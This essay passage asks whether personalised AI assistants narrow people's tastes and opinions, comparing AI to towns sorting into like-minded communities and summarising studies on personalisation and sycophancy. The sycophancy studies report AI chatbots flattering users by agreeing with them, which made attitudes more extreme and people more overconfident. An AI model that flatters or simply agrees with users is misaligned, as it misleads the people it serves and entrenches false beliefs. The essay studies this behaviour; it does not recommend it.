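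In a mixed town, Tom can see several ways of life, but they may gradually disappear if people copy whatever is most common. So sorting may preserve more ways of life while making each person less likely to come across them. Whether Tom gains from sorting depends on how much contact the towns have with each other, and on whether he could afford to move to one he had heard about.

### Personalised AI and the range of opinion

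An AI assistant adapted to one person or community could narrow people's views even if nobody moves to a more like-minded place. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. Recent experiments have tested parts of the idea, but mostly with individuals and often over a single conversation or a few days.

One of the clearest results is about tastes. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, took 1,000 Facebook users and repeatedly asked GPT-4o to choose between two pages that a user already followed. A generic version knew nothing about the user. A personalised version had the user's age, gender, some of their other pages and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared each version's choices with a random selection from the same pairs. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

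| | Generic AI | Personalised AI |
|---|---|---|
| How distinctive a user's pages were | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| How many kinds of topic they covered | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| How varied their followers' personalities were | +0.12 | −0.09 |

Personalisation kept users more distinct from each other but narrowed the range of topics chosen for each one. Sorting has a similar effect on towns. A second experiment, in which 348 people chose films, books or podcasts, found a similar trade-off. But the effects in the Facebook study were small, and both experiments measured what the AI chose for people, not whether their own tastes or values changed.

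In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy. But *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments, with 3,285 people and four political topics, in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. One reason may be that people treat agreement as evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* shows that even a perfectly rational person who sees only confirming examples will become surer of a false belief without getting closer to the truth.

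But Conlon and Schwardmann, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the reverse in a study of 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision. Their AI flattered people and gave them more reasons for what they already favoured, yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted otherwise. Perhaps even lopsided advice mentions a few considerations that people hadn't thought of. If so, an assistant's effect depends on what its users would otherwise have heard, and a flattering chatbot might broaden the views of someone whose friends all agree with them.

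Repeated use might change this, but there is little evidence. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about relationships every day for five days. Changes in how close they felt to the AI, and how useful they found it, came more from repeated use than from personalisation. The study covered trust, disclosure and advice, but not the range of people's opinions.

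Evidence about whole communities is weaker still. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated groups of people who talked to each other and to an AI. The AI influenced opinion more in groups of similar people, possibly because even a neutral model brought in a view that the group lacked. An assistant trained to share the group's outlook might not bring in such a view. The researchers present the simulated result as a hypothesis for others to test.

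Communities could also design their assistants to disagree. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots that opposed people's views changed their opinions more than the other kinds tested, but that people trusted them less. An assistant from the user's own side may avoid some of that distrust. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot with an assigned party and position. Polarization fell when the conversation challenged partisan expectations, which a chatbot from someone's own party could presumably do by disagreeing with them.

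Ruth's congregation could try something similar by asking its assistant to raise the best Christian objections to whatever most members believe. They might listen to these more readily than to Daniel. But they would hear only objections that a Christian could make, and the elders could switch the feature off whenever it started to change people's minds.
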